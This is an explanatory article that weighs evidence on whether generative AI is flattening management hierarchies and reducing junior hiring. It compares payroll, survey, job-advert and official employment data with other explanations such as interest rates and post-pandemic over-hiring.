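Middle managers spend much of their day collecting progress reports, passing on instructions and deciding who does what next. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, says AI can now handle scheduling, draft performance reviews, coordinate communication between teams and help set priorities. It also describes experiments in which 50 people report to one supervisor. Automating this routine work would let each manager supervise more people, as in the model in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*.

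The best-known evidence on AI and management comes from a study of programmers, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024). It covers the maintainers of open-source projects, who write code that anyone can use and manage other people's contributions. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, gave maintainers of highly ranked projects free access to Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Developers just above the cut-off for free access are much like those just below it, so a difference in how the two groups work is probably due to Copilot. According to MIT Sloan, the study followed 187,000 developers for a year before Copilot's launch and two years after it.

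Developers with free access to the AI tool spent more of their effort on coding and less on project management. They also worked alone more often, and the effects were larger for less skilled developers. GitHub's *Inside the research* reports that the effect was strongest in the first year but still present after two. The researchers attribute it to AI making coding easier and letting developers solve problems without asking anyone else.

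In this study, AI made coding more attractive and reduced the need to work with other people, but it did not do the management. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that AI could flatten hierarchies, but the maintainers were not middle managers and had no bosses deciding how many supervisors to keep. A company could cut managers in response, or find that nobody was reviewing the extra code. One of the researchers works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

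### How many people each manager supervises

The largest change in the span of control comes from small American firms. *The Manager Mass Exodus* (Terrazas, 2025) covers 8,500 businesses with 2 to 500 employees that used Gusto's payroll software continuously from January 2019 to September 2024. They had about three employees with no direct reports for each manager in 2019, and nearly six by the third quarter of 2024. Axios' *Middle managers fade as AI rises* (2025) presented this as the situation in mid-2025 and suggested that AI may be speeding up the change, but the data stop in 2024.

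A simple formula converts the span into managers' share of the workforce:

managers' share = 1 ÷ (1 + employees per manager)

A firm of 100 people would have 25 managers at a ratio of three employees per manager, and 15 at a ratio of 5.7.

The number probably doubled between 2019 and 2024, rather than between 2022 and 2024 as Terrazas's headline says. From 2022 to 2024 it rose by only 24 percent at firms with 2 to 9 employees and by 44 percent at those with 100 to 499. The larger rise at bigger firms could suggest that mid-sized firms are flattening fastest, but only 1.4 percent of the sample, or about 120 companies, had 100 or more employees.

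The pattern across industries is evidence against AI as the main cause. The number of employees per manager grew most in sectors such as transport, warehousing, education and health. It grew by less than one in information and professional services, which use AI far more. The rise also became steeper in early 2023, when hardly any small firms had adopted AI. Terrazas points instead to inflation and higher interest rates, which pushed firms to cut costs.

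Larger companies do not show the same change. In *Are teams getting bigger?*, Hanowell analysed ADP payroll data on more than 300,000 people at companies with at least 250 employees. Their average team shrank from 7.4 people in January 2019 to 6.9 in May 2020, then grew back to about 97 percent of its original size by May 2025. Technology teams shrank from 6.6 people to 5.3, even though technology companies had announced some of the most prominent cuts to management.

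Harter's *Span of Control*, published by the polling company Gallup, reports that the average number of people reporting to a manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. The average had been rising since 2013, but the median stayed at five to six between 2024 and 2025. A few very large teams can produce this result. For example, if nine managers have six people each and a tenth has 55, the average is 10.9. If the tenth manager's team grows to 67, the average rises to 12.1 with no change for the other nine.

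| Source | Who it covers | Period | People per manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrazas | 8,500 US firms with 2–500 staff | 2019 to September 2024 | About 3, rising to nearly 6 |
| Hanowell | US companies with at least 250 staff | January 2019 to May 2025 | 7.4, falling to about 7.2 |
| Harter | US managers surveyed by Gallup | 2024 to 2025 | Average up from 10.9 to 12.1, median unchanged |

AI can also narrow the span. If a firm uses AI to do junior work and hires fewer juniors, each manager has fewer people to supervise. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025) finds this in a model of workers who pass hard problems up to experts. In the model, the span shrinks at first because early AI either does some of the front-line work or lets less skilled people do it, and they ask for help more often. The span widens only later, once AI needs little help from experts.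 The shrinking technology teams fit the early stage, but the model doesn't explain why technology companies also hired managers faster than other staff.

### Job advertisements, layoffs and official counts

Job advertisements for middle managers were 42 percent lower in October 2024 than in April 2022, according to the workforce-data company Revelio Labs. Slashdot's *Middle Manager Hiring Has Plunged* (2024) took this figure from a Business Insider article. Quartz gives the same figure for "late 2025", but this appears to be the 2024 figure with a later date.

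Advertisements for middle managers peaked in April 2022, so any later month looks low by comparison. If a company's advertisements rise from 100 to 150 in a boom and then fall by 42 percent, they end at 87, only 13 percent below where they started. Part of the fall was also common to all jobs. If all advertisements had dropped by 30 percent, for example, those for middle managers would have fallen by only 17 percent relative to the rest. Middle managers still lost ground, because hiring for other positions had recovered somewhat by October 2024 while hiring for middle managers had not.

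Middle managers also became a larger share of people laid off. Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes, estimates that they made up 20 percent of layoffs in 2019 and 32 percent in 2023. Their share was 29 percent in 2024, compared with an average of 22 percent from 2018 to 2022, according to Korn Ferry's *The Great Flattening Experiment*. American companies had about 6 percent fewer middle managers at the end of 2024 than at the height of pandemic hiring, according to *Management Jobs Are Disappearing As Companies Push For Cost Cuts* (Ascott, 2024).

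The consulting firm Korn Ferry (2026) surveyed more than 16,000 professionals in 11 markets and reported that 42 percent of organisations had cut management roles in the past year. Because the respondents were employees, a large company could be counted many times. The survey also counts a firm that removed one post the same as a firm that removed a whole layer of management.

Official figures show a much smaller change. FRED's *Employed full time* series counts Americans who work full time as employees in management occupations.

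| Year | Managers employed full time (millions) |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 10.9 |
| 2019 | 13.9 |
| 2021 | 13.9 |
| 2022 | 14.9 |
| 2023 | 15.8 |
| 2024 | 15.5 |
| 2025 | 15.6 |

The number of managers fell by about 1 percent between 2023 and 2025, after growing by 13 percent in the previous two years. It remained 12 percent above its 2019 level. If managers everywhere had become as scarce as they did at Gusto's customers, their number would have fallen by more than 4 million between 2019 and 2025. Instead, it rose by 1.6 million.

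Gusto counts anyone with at least one direct report as a manager, such as a head cook, while the official series goes by occupation and includes chief executives and some managers without staff. Business Report's *Where did all the supervisors go?* describes a Washington Post analysis which found that the number of supervisors has fallen since about 2000 while the number of managers has grown, partly because employers retitled supervisors as managers. That would hide some losses among lower-level managers. The official count is still strong evidence against a collapse in management jobs, though it cannot rule out a fall of a few percent in the middle ranks.

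### Young workers in exposed jobs

The losses are larger for people aged 22 to 25. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' ADP data, employment of this age group in the two most exposed fifths of occupations fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three fifths, it grew by about 10 percent. The shortfall is

1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.19

so young workers in exposed jobs were 19 percent below where they would have been if they had kept pace with their less exposed peers. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

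Employers caused the decline mainly by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Slower hiring can quickly change a firm's age mix. If a firm with 100 staff normally replaces ten leavers a year with ten graduates, about 20 people have been there for less than two years. If it hires only five graduates in each of the next two years, its total staff falls by a tenth, but its number of recent recruits halves.

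Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with the AI assistant Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps them. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 10 percent for each additional standard deviation of automation, and the effect weakened steadily with age. Where AI mostly helped people, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. These results support the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge more readily than knowledge gained from experience.

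Hosseini and Lichtinger used online résumés and job advertisements to study more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters made up 3.7 percent of the firms but employed 16 percent of the workers, so the average adopter was about five times as large as the average non-adopter.

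Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed similar trends until the end of 2022. In the May 2026 version of the paper, junior employment at adopters had fallen about 9 percent relative to non-adopters six quarters later. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to. Slower hiring again explains most of the junior decline. At adopting firms, the tasks that AI can do also disappeared from advertisements for junior jobs.

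Junior hiring began to decline within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for a new technology to affect employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do later. If firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

### Evidence against an AI effect on young workers

Education accounts for part of the gap in the ADP data. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the difference was 9 points, and in another sample it was 6 points and no longer statistically significant. Young graduates may be doing badly for other reasons, such as schooling disrupted by the pandemic. But AI is good at the work that graduates learn to do, so removing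 the effect of education may remove part of the effect of AI.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the most exposed young workers fell behind the least exposed by 13 points in the ADP data but by 2 points in the American Community Survey, and the 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services. The ADP sample contains few firms with fewer than ten employees, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that some entry-level jobs may have moved to new small firms outside it. If so, part of the apparent loss would be a shift from large firms to small ones, which would fit the polarisation claim at the small end of an industry.

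Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data to compare the recent decline in young people's employment in exposed industries with the declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009. They measured each decline relative to other industries and subtracted the equivalent figure for older workers. The result was about 16 percent for the recent period, 15 percent around the 2001 recession and 18 percent around the 2008–2009 one. Young workers in these industries therefore lose ground in ordinary downturns too, probably because they depend most on new hiring.

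Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier downturns, but this time their employment seems to have held up, though Meng and Chen's estimate for them is imprecise. Their second source, a household survey, shows a relative decline of about 12 percent by one method and only 2 percent by another. They conclude that public data are not enough to attribute the decline to AI.

Remote work is another possible cause, because young people may learn less when their colleagues work from home. Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and hiring. The link remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to ADP data, so the studies probably disagree because their data differ.

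Studies of firms that use AI also disagree. Small Danish firms that adopted it cut back most on young graduates and on jobs exposed to AI. But an earlier Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and the heaviest AI spenders among Ramp's customers added entry-level staff. Employers appear to be hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, and AI probably explains some of the decline, but how much is uncertain.

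### The bottom rung and the middle

Employment data suggest that junior workers have lost more ground than those in the middle. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19 percent behind that of their peers, whereas the official count of managers has dropped by about 1 percent from its peak. The first figure is a gap between groups and the second is a change in a total, so they are not directly comparable, but the difference in size is large.

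The evidence from job advertisements is less clear. Indeed Hiring Lab found that advertisements for senior jobs rose 13.5 percent between January 2025 and May 2026, while those for mid-level jobs fell 6.7 percent and those for entry-level jobs fell 6.3 percent. Mid-level here refers to seniority and includes many people who manage nobody. On this measure, demand has risen for senior staff and fallen about equally for everyone else.

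Over a longer period, entry-level jobs did worse. In August 2025, Revelio Labs reported that openings for entry-level graduate jobs were more than 35 percent below their January 2023 level, while openings for more senior roles had begun to recover. Learning News' *External job moves slow as hiring thresholds rise*, also based on Revelio data, reports that employers cut junior hiring more than mid-level and senior hiring. Managers and entry-level workers each made up a smaller share of staff at AI-native startups than at similar firms, and both shares were lower by about the same proportion.

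Losses of junior jobs can reach the middle later, because firms usually fill middle-level jobs by promoting junior staff. Suppose a firm cuts its graduate recruitment from 20 a year to 12. If half of each year's recruits stay long enough for promotion, the firm will eventually have 6 candidates a year instead of 10. It could fill the gap by hiring from other firms, unless those firms had also stopped training juniors.

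### Over-hiring, interest rates and AI as an excuse

Firms had hired unusually many managers before they began to cut. The official count of managers rose by 1.8 million in the two years to 2023, and O'Reilly notes that management layers grew rapidly during the hiring sprees of 2021 and 2022. The economist Diane Swonk described weak hiring to Fortune as "a bit of a hangover" from that surge. The small fall in the number of managers since 2023 is consistent with firms correcting their earlier overhiring, which could have happened without AI.

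The timing also points to interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022. Advertisements for middle managers peaked in April, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. A change in US tax rules that year also made research and software staff more expensive. These causes explain less of the decline in young workers' jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that are similarly sensitive to interest rates and found the same 18-point gap. Their measure of sensitivity relies mostly on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some effects on office work. But the gap kept widening after rates had stopped rising and begun to fall, and it remained when they excluded technology firms.

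Employers may also blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, cut about 20 percent of its staff while reporting record revenue, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, defended the idea that AI can replace layers of coordination, according to Fortune (2026). Record revenue makes a shortage of customers an unlikely reason for the cuts, but the company may have over-hired earlier or faced pressure for higher profits. As with Block and Baker McKenzie, the company's own explanation is weak evidence that AI caused the cuts.

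Reported management cuts barely increased between Korn Ferry's last two surveys, although AI use grew considerably. In the earlier survey, cited by Fortune, 41 percent of employees said their company had trimmed management layers in the past year. The 2026 figure for cuts to management roles was 42 percent. If AI were the main reason for the cuts, they should have spread as firms adopted it. The surveys may have worded the question differently, so this comparison is only suggestive.

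### Do firms need managers to make AI work?

Some consultants and researchers argue that cutting managers makes AI less useful, because someone has to decide where to use it, check the results and persuade staff to change how they work. In Korn Ferry's 2026 survey, 52 percent of workers credited their managers with encouraging experimentation, but 55 percent of the remaining managers were exhausted, and 39 percent of workers said a lack of managers left them without direction. Ben Hardy of London Business School told Quartz that firms still need people to coordinate between departments, and that tasks which look simple often are not.

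Employers seem to value leadership skills more than they used to. Revelio Labs reported in March 2026 that jobs requiring these skills had begun to pay noticeably more than similar jobs that didn't, after paying about the same from 2022 to mid-2023. The share of advertisements in which employers asked for leadership rose most for middle-management jobs, by 3.2 percentage points in a year. Firms may therefore want fewer middle managers but expect more from each.

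None of this measures whether AI works better at firms that keep their managers. Korn Ferry sells leadership advice, and a worker's praise for a manager is little evidence of output. McElheran and colleagues provide better evidence from American manufacturers. They found that older plants that adopted AI lost productivity, partly because they dropped management practices such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff. Middle managers often run such reviews, although the study did not count managers.

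The model in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* suggests that a firm creates bottlenecks if it removes experts too early, because they have to handle more exceptions and check more work while AI still makes many mistakes. Once AI needs less help, the same firm can safely have each expert support more workers. Experts in the model are not always managers, so a company could keep its senior engineers and still remove supervisors who only pass on information.

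Wider spans can also reduce training. Fortune (2026) argues that coaching and mentoring are the first things to go when a manager has 12 people to look after instead of six. If each person needs an hour of coaching a week, the larger team would take up 12 hours of a 40-hour week instead of 6. Gallup found that managers already spend a median of 40 percent of their time, or 16 hours, on their own individual work, which would leave 12 hours for everything else. Young recruits, whom employers are already hiring in smaller numbers, would probably lose the most.
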